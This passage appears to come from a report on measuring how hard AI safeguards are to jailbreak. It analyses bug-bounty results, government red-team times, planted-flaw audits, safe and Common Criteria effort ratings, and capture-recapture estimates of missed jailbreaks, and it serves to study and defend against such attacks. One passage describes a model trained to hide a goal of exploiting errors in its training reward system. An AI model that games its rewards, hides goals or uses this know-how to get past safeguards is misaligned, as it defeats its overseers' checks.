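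The people who tried the Bramah lock were looking for the flaw that Hobbs exploited, but the Swiss Post contest of 2019 had a different weakness. Swiss Post, the national postal service, invited the public to attack its electronic voting system for four weeks, and more than 3,000 people registered. They found 16 confirmed faults, all of the lowest severity, and none broke into the system.

Meanwhile the researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague examined the system's source code and found a flaw in the mathematical proof meant to show that nobody had altered the votes during counting. Someone who controlled the relevant servers could have changed votes and still produced a proof that looked valid. The researchers later found another serious flaw, in the mechanism that lets voters check their own votes. Swiss Post did not offer the system for the national vote that May.

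A contestant attacking the live system from outside had very little chance of finding the flaw in the counting proof. Reviewers with the code evidently had a good chance, because two other researchers found it independently. The contest gave reasonable evidence against easy break-ins but almost none about the cryptography. An assessor therefore needs to estimate detection power separately for each kind of flaw, and large numbers of contestants will not make up for a lack of access.

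### The next generation of classifiers

Anthropic kept testing its classifiers with bounty hunters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions. The "last generation" is a version of the earlier design, with separate filters for questions and answers. The exchange classifier reads each answer together with its question. The two-stage version saves money by sending only suspicious exchanges to its larger classifier. In the production version, the first screening is a check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute.

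The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got adequate answers to at least six of eight weapons questions, and as universal if it got adequate answers to all eight.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
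| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version. Unlike the 2025 prototype, it is practical to use, since it refused only 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Anthropic says it has the lowest successful attack rate of any approach the company has tested.

However, the production version had the smallest test. If every query had the same chance of success, and the production version were as vulnerable to universal jailbreaks as the previous generation, testers would find an average of about 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and none about 32% of the time. The null result is therefore only weak evidence that the new system is less vulnerable to universal jailbreaks.

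The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is a little more informative. The production version yielded one, and a system as weak as the last generation would have yielded one or none about 12% of the time. That result would be unsurprising if the production version were as vulnerable as the two-stage version, which would yield one or none nearly half the time.

These calculations may be slightly unfair to the production version. Its testers received sample questions, grading guides and a larger reward for universal jailbreaks, all of which should have made each query more productive. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions since the earlier tests. Even so, the table is much stronger evidence that Anthropic improved on the last generation than that the production version has no universal jailbreak.

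The two-stage version is the most useful case for an assessor, because its null result turned out to be wrong. Bounty hunters sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty on the production version received about a third as many queries, so its null result does not rule out flaws that such experts could find.

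### Claude Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic ran another round of tests before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The model was so capable at hacking that the company added safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Testers had to get the model to complete realistic tasks such as exploiting a vulnerability or writing ransomware. A universal jailbreak here is one that unlocks most or all such tasks.

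Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a bounty run with Gray Swan, an AI security company. By 5 June the public part of the bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two jailbreaks worked on individual tasks, both relatively simple ones.

Participants in the public part of the bounty attacked an older model, Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A private part tested Fable 5 itself and also had no successes, but it received only 2,000 submissions. At launch the company said the bounty had produced no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing", according to ITPro. An assessor would need the system card to learn which model the public had attacked.

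Anthropic also lists conditions that weakened the bounty. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. Criminals using the released product would not necessarily face those limits.

Testers with more freedom made faster progress. Within a few hours, the UK government's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get whole tasks done. The institute was still working on the jailbreak when Anthropic released the model. It warned that it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test, so its times do not measure how the safeguards compare with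 others.

A private company, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards to exploit a flaw in Firefox. Trajectory Labs had devised the attack against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it. The company spent roughly five more days on a published attack technique and found no universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task without success.

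This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak before launch. But expert teams got further in a few days than the public did in 1,000 hours, which suggests that the public bounty was unlikely to reveal how well the model would resist expert attacks. The exact claim being certified also matters. A certificate saying that the model would not answer single questions about cyberattacks would have been in doubt within hours, whereas one about long automated tasks could have survived the same tests.

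Assessors can still use hours to compare campaigns roughly, if they remember how unequal those hours are. The table gives each campaign's power to detect a flaw as hard to find as the universal jailbreak in the 2025 demo, which took about 3,700 hours of collective effort. It also gives the probability that such a flaw exists after a null result, if the assessor starts at 50%.

| Campaign | Estimated hours | Detection power | Chance of a flaw after the null result |
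| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 bounty | 3,000 | 56% | 31% |
| Production classifiers | 1,736 | 37% | 38% |
| Fable 5 public bounty | 1,000 | 24% | 43% |

Even these figures are too precise, because the rate of one in 3,700 hours comes from a single success. The 95% interval around it runs from about one in 660 hours to one in 146,000, so the power of the Fable 5 bounty could be anywhere from below 1% to 78%, before allowing for differences in skill, access and subject.

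Anthropic does not claim that the safeguards are perfect, but it expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on 12 June when the US government imposed export controls on the model, puts the total testing at thousands of hours and describes the eventual discovery of universal jailbreaks as likely. An assessor who agrees might start with a 99% probability that a universal jailbreak exists, and a null result at 60% power would lower that only to about 98%. This assessor would do better to ask how much effort a successful attack would take.

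### Planting known flaws

Most estimates of detection power so far are guesses or rates taken from another test. An assessor can measure detection power more directly by planting flaws. The developer prepares a copy of the system with a weakness it has created or deliberately left unfixed, and does not tell the testers what the weakness is. If the testers find six of ten planted flaws, the best estimate of their power to detect flaws of that kind is 60%.

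With only ten planted flaws, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 26% to 88%. An assessor who starts at a 50% probability that the real system has such a flaw would, after a null result, end up between 11% and 43%. Finding every planted flaw is more convincing, but by the rule of three, testers who find all 30 of 30 could still be missing up to about 10% of such flaws.

Anthropic tried this on a small scale in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting known errors in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model messages as a customer would,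 did not.

The game measured the power of an audit instead of assuming it, and the result fits the Swiss Post case, where access was also decisive. But the samples are tiny. Even for the teams with full access, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Participants in an auditing game also have good reason to expect a flaw, so they may search harder than a team that half expects the system to be sound. And the planted flaw was a hidden goal, so the result doesn't show how well the same teams would find jailbreaks.

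A similar test for jailbreaks would be fairly easy to arrange. Anthropic already knows of universal jailbreaks for several of its older systems, including the two-stage version, and could give participants in its next bounty unlabelled copies of those systems along with the new one. If the participants broke most of the old systems and failed on the new one, the null result would be much stronger evidence than it is now. Including systems whose jailbreaks originally took 10, 30 and 100 hours to find would also show how quickly detection power falls as flaws get harder to find.

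Some of the company's past tests came close to this by accident. The 2025 bounty contained an unintended software error, which at least one participant found. The two-stage version had universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters missed. The universal jailbreaks that bounty hunters found in the last generation and the exchange classifier are less useful for measuring power. They are on record only because the bounty succeeded, so counting them would make the bounty look better than it is.

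Developers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, so planting more flaws doesn't test whether attackers can find other kinds. If Swiss Post had hidden ten weaknesses in its web servers and contestants had found them all, Swiss Post would have learned that the contestants were good at attacking web servers, but the flaw in the counting proof would still have been there.

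## Measuring attacker effort

By December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A certifier who called a model unbreakable would probably be wrong, but certifying how much work a break requires could still be useful. To check such a claim, an assessor needs a unit of effort and a way to compare attackers who differ in skill, access and tools.

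### Effort in place of operating time

Engineers usually state reliability as a time, such as the average number of hours before a machine fails. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether security could have similar measures. Time alone does not work, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the effort that attackers spend, which includes money, time, skill, experience and work done elsewhere, such as practising on a different system.

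Let E be the effort that attackers spend before the next breach. The probability that the system survives an amount of effort e is then

R(e) = P(E > e)

If every hour of attack has the same small chance λ of success, whatever came before it, this becomes

R(e) = exp(−λe)

If λ is one in 1,000 hours and attackers put in 500 hours a month, the system has a 61% chance of surviving a month. If publicity brings in ten times as many attackers, that chance drops below 1%, although the system is the same. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treated resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, and the amount of effort attackers put in as a property of its surroundings. An assessor can test the system's resistance in advance but can only guess how much effort attackers will put in.

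The analogy is weakest where it assumes a constant chance of success. Attackers tend to try their most promising ideas first, which should make each further hour less productive, but they also learn about the system as they go, which should have the opposite effect. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two tendencies might cancel out, but had no data to settle it. They also argued that security has no fixed operational profile, since attackers drop exhausted approaches and invent attacks nobody had imagined. R(e) may also never fall to zero, because even unlimited effort might not produce a breach.

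The constant-rate formula also treats 1,000 people who attack for an hour each as equal to one person who attacks for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this, and Schneier later did too. Failed attempts can also be valuable. For example, an attacker who has ruled out half of all possible passwords could sell that knowledge, and the buyer would need less effort to get in.

The 1993 paper suggested experiments with "tame" attackers, and *On measurement of operational security*, by Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues, describes a pilot. Two members of that team, Erland Jonsson and Tomas Olovsson, published a fuller analysis in 1997, based on experiments in which students attacked a computer system. They divided an attacker's work into learning, standard-attack and invention phases. During the standard-attack phase, the times between breaches fitted the constant-rate model. This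 result is encouraging for campaigns that rely on known techniques, but less helpful for a well-defended AI model, where attackers may have to invent new ones.

### Burglary ratings for safes

Certifiers have rated safes by attacker effort for decades. In the United States, Underwriters Laboratories rates burglary-resistant safes under its UL 687 standard. A TL-15 safe has withstood 15 minutes of attack with hand tools, drills and other portable power tools. A TL-30 safe has withstood 30 minutes against a longer list of tools that includes power saws. Testers add cutting torches for the TRTL-30 rating, and explosives for the 60-minute TXTL-60 rating.

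The minutes are net working time on the safe, so the clock stops when testers change tools or rest. For the TL ratings, the testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through it. They can study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand.

Each rating therefore depends on a definition of success, a list of tools, a rule for counting time and an informed attacker. Published reports of AI campaigns rarely specify all four. In Anthropic's 2025 bounty, for example, the 3,000 hours were an estimate of how long participants had worked, and participants chose their own tools.

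The European standard for safes, EN 1143-1, scores attacks with different tools on a single scale. Testers multiply the minutes of attack by a coefficient for the tool, then add a fixed amount for using the tool, to get a total in "resistance units". With invented coefficients of 10 for a power cutter and 2 for a hand tool, five minutes of cutting would equal 25 minutes of work by hand, before the fixed amounts are added. Nobody has agreed on coefficients for an hour of expert jailbreaking or a thousand automated prompts.

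A burglar has to repeat the physical work on every safe, so the time a prepared crew needs is a good measure of protection. AI models are different because someone who has a universal jailbreak can often reuse it in seconds. Nearly all the effort goes into finding the jailbreak, and timed tests of safes leave out that kind of preparation.

### The Common Criteria table

The Common Criteria, the family of standards behind the EU's EUCC certificates, covers discovery as well as execution. Evaluators look for ways to attack a product and score each one on five factors, which EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM* lists as time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment. The total is the attack's "attack potential", and the product is only as strong as its lowest-scoring successful attack. The scheme's general evaluation manual gives these points:

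| Factor | Levels and points |
| --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three months 10, four months 13, five months 15, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
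| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Restricted knowledge is information that the developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive knowledge stays within particular teams, and only a few people have critical knowledge. The window of opportunity depends on how long attackers need access to the product, how many copies they need and whether they might be noticed.

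Evaluators then turn the total into a level:

| Total points | Attack potential required | Strongest attackers the product resists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated levels |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | Basic |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-basic |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | High |

The points reflect expert judgement about what makes an attack hard, not measured rates, and a point does not stand for a fixed number of hours. An attack that requires critical knowledge gets 11 points for that requirement, slightly more than an attack gets for taking three months.

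An AI version of the table would have precedent, since some industries have already adapted it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025) is the EU's version for smart cards, and EURO-MILS proposed values for systems that keep programs strictly separated on one machine.

### Scoring a hypothetical jailbreak campaign

Suppose two specialists find a universal jailbreak for a chatbot after 12 days. They wrote their own attack software and ran it on rented processors. The developer let them see how its filter classified every attempt and exempted their accounts from bans. The effort score should reflect what the attack required, which may be less than what this team had.

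| Factor | Lowest defensible score | Highest defensible score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | 2: twelve days | 2: twelve days |
| Expertise | 3: a proficient person could have run similar software | 6: only an expert could have written it |
| Knowledge | 0: the finished jailbreak works without the filter's verdicts | 7: the team could not have found it without them |
| Opportunity | 0: anyone can open an account | 4: ordinary attackers would lose dozens of accounts to bans |
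| Equipment | 0: a laptop and rented processors | 4: extensive attack software counts as specialised |
| Total | 5 | 23 |

A chatbot that scores 5 points does not resist even basic attackers, while one that scores 23 resists moderate attackers and is two points short of the top level. The two columns give these different scores to the same campaign and the same jailbreak, so the current table is too vague for certifying chatbots.

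Knowledge accounts for the largest part of the gap. The developer could narrow it by asking an equally skilled team to attack without the verdicts. Opportunity is hard to score because the manual was written for physical products, which attackers must obtain samples of, whereas anyone can use a chatbot until the developer closes their account. The opportunity score therefore depends on how quickly the developer bans attackers and how easily they can come back.

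The smart-card rules also account for the fact that repeating an attack can be much easier than finding it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) gives the example of a script published on the internet. Evaluators score finding and repeating the attack separately, then add the two scores. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips and devices, warns in a presentation that "scaling of attacks is catastrophic".

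Adding the scores for finding and using a jailbreak makes little sense when anyone can copy it. Finding the one in the example might score 23 points, but someone who pastes it into a chat window needs only a few minutes and no expertise or equipment, which scores 0 on the general table, so the total is still 23. An AI certificate should give the two scores separately, because the first applies to the attacker who finds the jailbreak and the second to everyone who gets it afterwards.

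### Hours, queries, computing and money

Hours are the most familiar unit for AI testing, but automation has made them hard to interpret. A tester can send far more prompts in an hour with a script than by typing. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes AISI's testers using a custom algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts.

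Developers can count queries exactly from their logs, but some queries take far more effort to prepare than others. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, also point out that a test with a fixed limit hides differences below that limit. If attackers get ten tries, a model that complies on the first and one that complies on the tenth both have a 100% failure rate.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacker effort by counting computing operations. A language model with N parameters performs about 2NL operations to process L tokens, or word fragments, so a model with 7 billion parameters performs about 3.5 trillion to process 250 tokens. The researchers add up the operations of the target, the model that judges its answers and any model that helps the attacker. They then calculate the average number of operations used per request by the point at which an attack has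 succeeded on half of the requests.

The study tested ten open models with three attacks and allowed up to ten queries per request. The table gives the results on 200 harmful requests for two sizes of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Attack | Small model (0.5 billion parameters) | Larger model (7 billion parameters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 trillion operations | 22.8 trillion |
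| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 trillion | 38.9 trillion |
| Search using the target's internal calculations | 20.0 trillion | 399.7 trillion |

The larger model looks 20 times as robust in the last row but less than three times as robust in the first. An attacker can choose the method that takes the least effort, so the template figure is the relevant one for a certificate. A developer who reported only the attack that takes the most effort would make the model look much safer than it is.

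By this measure, later training can also undo earlier gains. In Tulu 3, a family of open models available at several stages of training, the template attack took 52.4 trillion operations after an early stage but 25.7 trillion in the final version. The number of operations needed to breach a single model also varied by up to about five times between categories of harm, so an average can hide a category in which the model is easier to breach.

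These amounts of computing are tiny in practical terms. The attack that used the most computing took at most about 10 hours on one graphics processor for all 200 requests, or three minutes each. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is ten cents per request. Computing cost is a good way to compare automated attacks, but it doesn't include the work researchers did to invent them.

Developers' own searches are much larger. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports more than 700,000 hours of automated search for universal jailbreaks, measured in equivalent hours on an A100, a common AI processor. At the same assumed price, that would cost about $1.4 million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates 200,000 hours for the later model. But this estimate covers only one part of the search and leaves out the computing that the attacking models used, so the lower number doesn't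 show that OpenAI tested Astra less.

Even the larger search could not replace human experts. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised the system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. AISI's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, which must have helped. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that AISI reported.

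Measuring effort in money allows labour, computing and accounts to be added together. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold between models. But a dollar total depends on assumed prices. An attack that takes 20 expert hours and $500 of computing costs $3,500 if the expert charges $150 an hour, and $500 if the expert is an unpaid hobbyist. An assessor should therefore record the hours, queries and computing separately and calculate the total from them, because readers who have only the total cannot recalculate it when prices change.

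### The UK AI Security Institute's times

AISI's measurements of how long its experts take to break AI safeguards are the best-known measurements of attacker effort in this field. In one pair of tests, the experts searched two leading systems, released six months apart, for a universal jailbreak that would yield answers about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, which AISI describes as a roughly 40-fold increase.

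In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), the head of AISI's red team gives further comparisons and calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric".

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful topics and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

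The last row is especially important for certification because a developer could accurately advertise that experts needed five hours to jailbreak the model, while someone with a different harmful request needed ten minutes. Developers must therefore specify the topic when they report attacker effort. Davies attributes the gains to developers' investment in defences for particular subjects, and AISI found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack.

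The 40-fold increase is probably a real improvement, but it is based on only one measured time per system. If the two systems were equally hard to break and every hour had the same chance of success, the second test would take at least 42 times as long as the first only about 2% of the time. If the hourly chance of success was constant for each system but could differ between them, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. AISI also picked this pair to illustrate progress, so it may not be typical.

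The two times also measure different work. The testers found and applied a publicly known weakness in the first system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. In Common Criteria terms, the 10 minutes went mostly to exploitation and the seven hours mostly to identification. If someone published the second jailbreak, the next attacker might also need only 10 minutes, until the developer blocked it.

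AISI's more recent times are of the same order of magnitude. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI's partial jailbreaks of Fable 5 took between hours and days.

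The attack times of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 do not show that safeguards have stopped improving, because one test was about biology and the other about hacking, and the testers have also improved. Davies says that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time developers have made progress, so a system that took six hours to break in 2026 may be better defended than one that took six hours in 2024. To separate improvements in safeguards from improvements in attacks, AISI could keep a copy of an old system and attack it again with its current methods.

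### Converting one attacker's effort into another's

A certificate that covers attacks by ordinary criminals cannot rely only on how long an expert takes. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but does not say how much longer. An assessor could measure the difference by timing experts and novices on the same system, one known to have a universal jailbreak.

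Suppose ten experts all find the jailbreak and spend 100 hours between them. A hundred novices spend 2,000 hours in total, and only four succeed. The experts have one success per 10 hours and the novices one per 500, so an expert hour is worth about 50 novice hours. The calculation has to include the hours of the novices who gave up, because an average over only the four who succeeded would make novices look much more capable than they are.

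Four successes are too few to estimate the conversion factor precisely. Even if the experts' rate were known exactly, the factor's 95% interval would run from about 20 to 180. The factor also depends on the kind of attack. When a working jailbreak is already public, experts and novices may both need ten minutes, so the factor is close to one. For an attack that requires invention, most novices might never succeed, and no number of novice hours would be equivalent to expert time.

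Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed giving testers extra access to make up for a determined attacker's greater effort. Judging whether the access is sufficient requires an estimate of how much attacker effort it replaces. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let outside testers read the safety monitor's reasoning and see immediately how its filters had classified each attempt. OpenAI says privileged access made jailbreaks easier to discover in the later GPT-6 Astra, but does not estimate how much easier.

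If extra access can only help, outsiders with equal skill and tools should need at least as long, on average, as the privileged testers did, even if we don't know how much the access helped. The testers' time is therefore useful evidence for a certificate that promises a minimum effort. Extra access also makes a null result more convincing, such as the one from the four private firms that had some of this access and found no qualifying jailbreak for Astra. But access cannot replace every kind of skill. A tester who sees the filter's verdicts may waste fewer attempts and still miss an attack that a more inventive attacker would think of.

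A developer could measure the value of access by randomly assigning testers to work with or without it. If testers needed five hours on average with access and 20 without, an hour of testing with access would count as four hours without it. The experiment would cost much less than 700,000 hours of computing and would also settle the disputed knowledge score in the hypothetical campaign.

The effort of AI attackers is the hardest to convert, because their abilities change so quickly. In 2026 AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its most difficult hacking test and predicted that no model released that year would pass it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, or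 roughly $11 an hour.

This was a test of hacking, so it does not show how long the same model would take to jailbreak a chatbot. Franco's automated attacks on Anthropic's models, which needed no human expert, are more relevant to that question. If one person can supervise 20 such attacks at once, an hour of human work produces 20 hours of attack. A claim that attackers need 40 human hours could then become false without any change to the certified system. Measuring effort in computing time has a similar problem. OpenAI notes that newer attacking models, including GPT-Red, make its testing more effective for the same amount of computing.

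Ratings for safes avoid some of this trouble because they specify the tools. A TL-30 rating does not cover cutting torches, however common torches become. An effort claim for an AI system could likewise specify the models and software that testers used to attack it, and the date. "At least 40 expert hours with the attack tools available in December 2026" is a narrower claim than "at least 40 hours", but an assessor could check it. Buyers would still have to find out whether criminals had since acquired better tools.

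## Estimating the attacks that testers did not find

When a red-team campaign ends, the assessor has a list of successful attacks and needs to know how many others the testers missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and two of their methods estimate how many were missed from how often the same finds recur. Another approach is to define a large set of possible attacks, try a random sample and estimate what share of the whole set would succeed. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, did this with four leading models in July 2026.

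### Overlap between two teams

Suppose two red teams attack the same chatbot separately. Team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 6 of these are the same. Team B therefore found 30% of team A's flaws. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the system, its 15 finds are 30% of the total, which must be about 50:

N ≈ (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

The teams found 29 different flaws between them, out of an estimated total of about 50, so about 21 are still unknown. Ecologists call the method capture-recapture because they mark the animals in one catch, release them and count how many turn up in the next.

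The estimate depends heavily on the overlap. With 4 flaws in common instead of 6, it would be 75, and with none there would be no estimate. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 50 to 47, and an approximate 95% interval is 35 to 80.

The method assumes that team B is no more likely to find a flaw that team A found than one that team A missed. This is rarely true of jailbreaks, since some are much easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, which each team has a 60% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, which each team has a 5% chance of finding. On average, each team finds 16 flaws, and the two have 7.4 in common. The formula then gives about 35 flaws instead of 100, because both teams mostly find the easy ones.

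Real jailbreaks seem to cluster. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty participants, British and American government testers, and published papers, and 19 of them relied on the same broad technique. The researchers chose which jailbreaks to include, so this doesn't show how common the technique is in general, but two teams with similar training may well look in the same places.

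Teams that divide the work cause the opposite error. If one team looks mainly for biological jailbreaks and the other for hacking ones, they will find few of the same attacks, and the estimate of missed attacks will be much too high.

The system also has to stay the same while both teams attack it, which is rare shortly before a launch. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private organisations attacked the model's safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June 2026, and OpenAI improved the safeguards as their findings came in. A flaw that one team reported could therefore have disappeared before another team looked for it. To use capture-recapture, OpenAI would have had to give every team the same frozen version and keep each team's findings separate until the end.

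### The chance that the next find is new

A single campaign can also support an estimate, provided that people sometimes report the same jailbreak. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method during wartime codebreaking, and it needs only two counts:

P(next find is new) ≈ kinds found exactly once / all finds

Suppose a contest produces 40 valid reports of 20 different jailbreaks. Contestants reported 12 of the jailbreaks once, 4 of them twice and 4 of them five times. The Good–Turing estimate is 12/40, so there is about a 30% chance that the next valid report will describe a jailbreak nobody has reported yet.

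This works because a jailbreak described in only one report would still have been new if that report had arrived last. Of the 40 reports, 12 describe such a jailbreak. With so few reports, the estimate is imprecise, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 10% to 50%.

The 30% is a probability, so it doesn't show how many jailbreaks the contestants missed. They could have missed a few fairly common ones or hundreds of rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao devised a related formula that gives a rough minimum for the number missed. It squares the number of kinds found once and divides by twice the number of kinds found twice. Here that is 12²/(2 × 4), or 18 more jailbreaks.

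Marcel Böhme brought these methods to software in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He studied fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many generated inputs to try to make it fail. Böhme treats each input as a caught animal and each kind of program behaviour, such as running a particular piece of code, as a species. Even if no input has exposed a bug, the tester can estimate the chance that the next input will produce a new species. If every bug would also show up as a new species, the chance that the next input exposes a first bug cannot be higher than that.

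This would be useful when a campaign finds no jailbreaks and so has none to count. Testers could sort failed attempts by how the safeguards responded, for instance by which filter stopped them and how far the model's answer had got. If new kinds of response were still turning up regularly at the end of the campaign, the testers probably stopped too soon. However, the method has no track record on AI safeguards, and it would depend on sorting the responses sensibly.

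### Contest entries are not independent draws

The Good–Turing method assumes that each find is an independent draw and that the probabilities stay fixed. Contestants copy each other, which breaks the assumption. Suppose someone posts one of the more popular jailbreaks online and 160 people submit it. The contest now has 200 valid reports, so the estimate falls from 30% to 12/200, or 6%, even though the system has as many undiscovered jailbreaks as before.

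Rules against duplicates push the estimate the other way. If organisers accept only the first report of each jailbreak, every jailbreak appears on the list once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next will be new, however thorough the search has been. To use either method, an assessor therefore needs the duplicates as well as the accepted entries, and a record of which contestants worked together or started from something they had read.

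Attackers also learn from earlier attempts. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz studied fuzzers that use earlier results to choose later inputs. They found that estimators designed for purely random inputs substantially underestimated the chance of a new discovery, so a tester who relied on them could stop far too early. Such estimators will probably also underestimate the chance of a new jailbreak when human contestants learn from each refusal.

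### FAR.AI's search through 100 million combinations

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in half of their study, *AI Security Leaderboard*, by having software choose the attacks at random. They collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote their own version of each because developers tend to block well-known prompts. Twenty-three of the blocks are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and the rest add to the request or change its form. There are more than 100 million valid combinations.

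The software drew 1,000 of these at random, spread evenly over the 23 core strategies. An experienced red-teamer also put together 500 by hand, keeping the even spread over core strategies but choosing the other blocks from experience of what tends to work.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, and the other half openly stated a harmful purpose. Trying all 1,500 attacks with every request on four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so Timm and colleagues eliminated weak attacks in stages.

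| Stage | Requests per domain | Success rate needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 50% |
| 3 | All 72 | 75% |

An attack could advance against one model in one domain and drop out everywhere else. If it reached 75% in the last stage, the researchers counted it as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. A language model graded every answer. To pass, an answer had to comply, address the request, and contain enough of the expected harmful content.

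The screening probably discarded few good attacks by chance. An attack that gets passing grades on 75% of requests has only about a 3% chance of scoring below four out of eight in the first stage.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-built attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
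| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Per attack, the expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. But the two searches found the same weak points. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert evidently made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

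Only the random results support an estimate for the whole set of combinations. On Grok 4.5, about 6.3% of the combinations should be universal jailbreaks, with a 95% interval from 5% to 8%. The expert's 77% can't be applied to the whole set, because the expert picked attacks that were likely to succeed.

For the two models with no finds, the rule of three puts the share of working attacks below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so this search could not show that the set contains no working attacks. The expert's 500 failures add some reassurance, because similar attacks did so well on Grok and Gemini, but there is no formula for how much.

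Timm and colleagues also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. In biology, ten expert-built attacks worked on Grok 4.3 and none worked on Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. An assessor who checked only biology would have concluded that Grok was getting safer.

### Counting distinct jailbreaks

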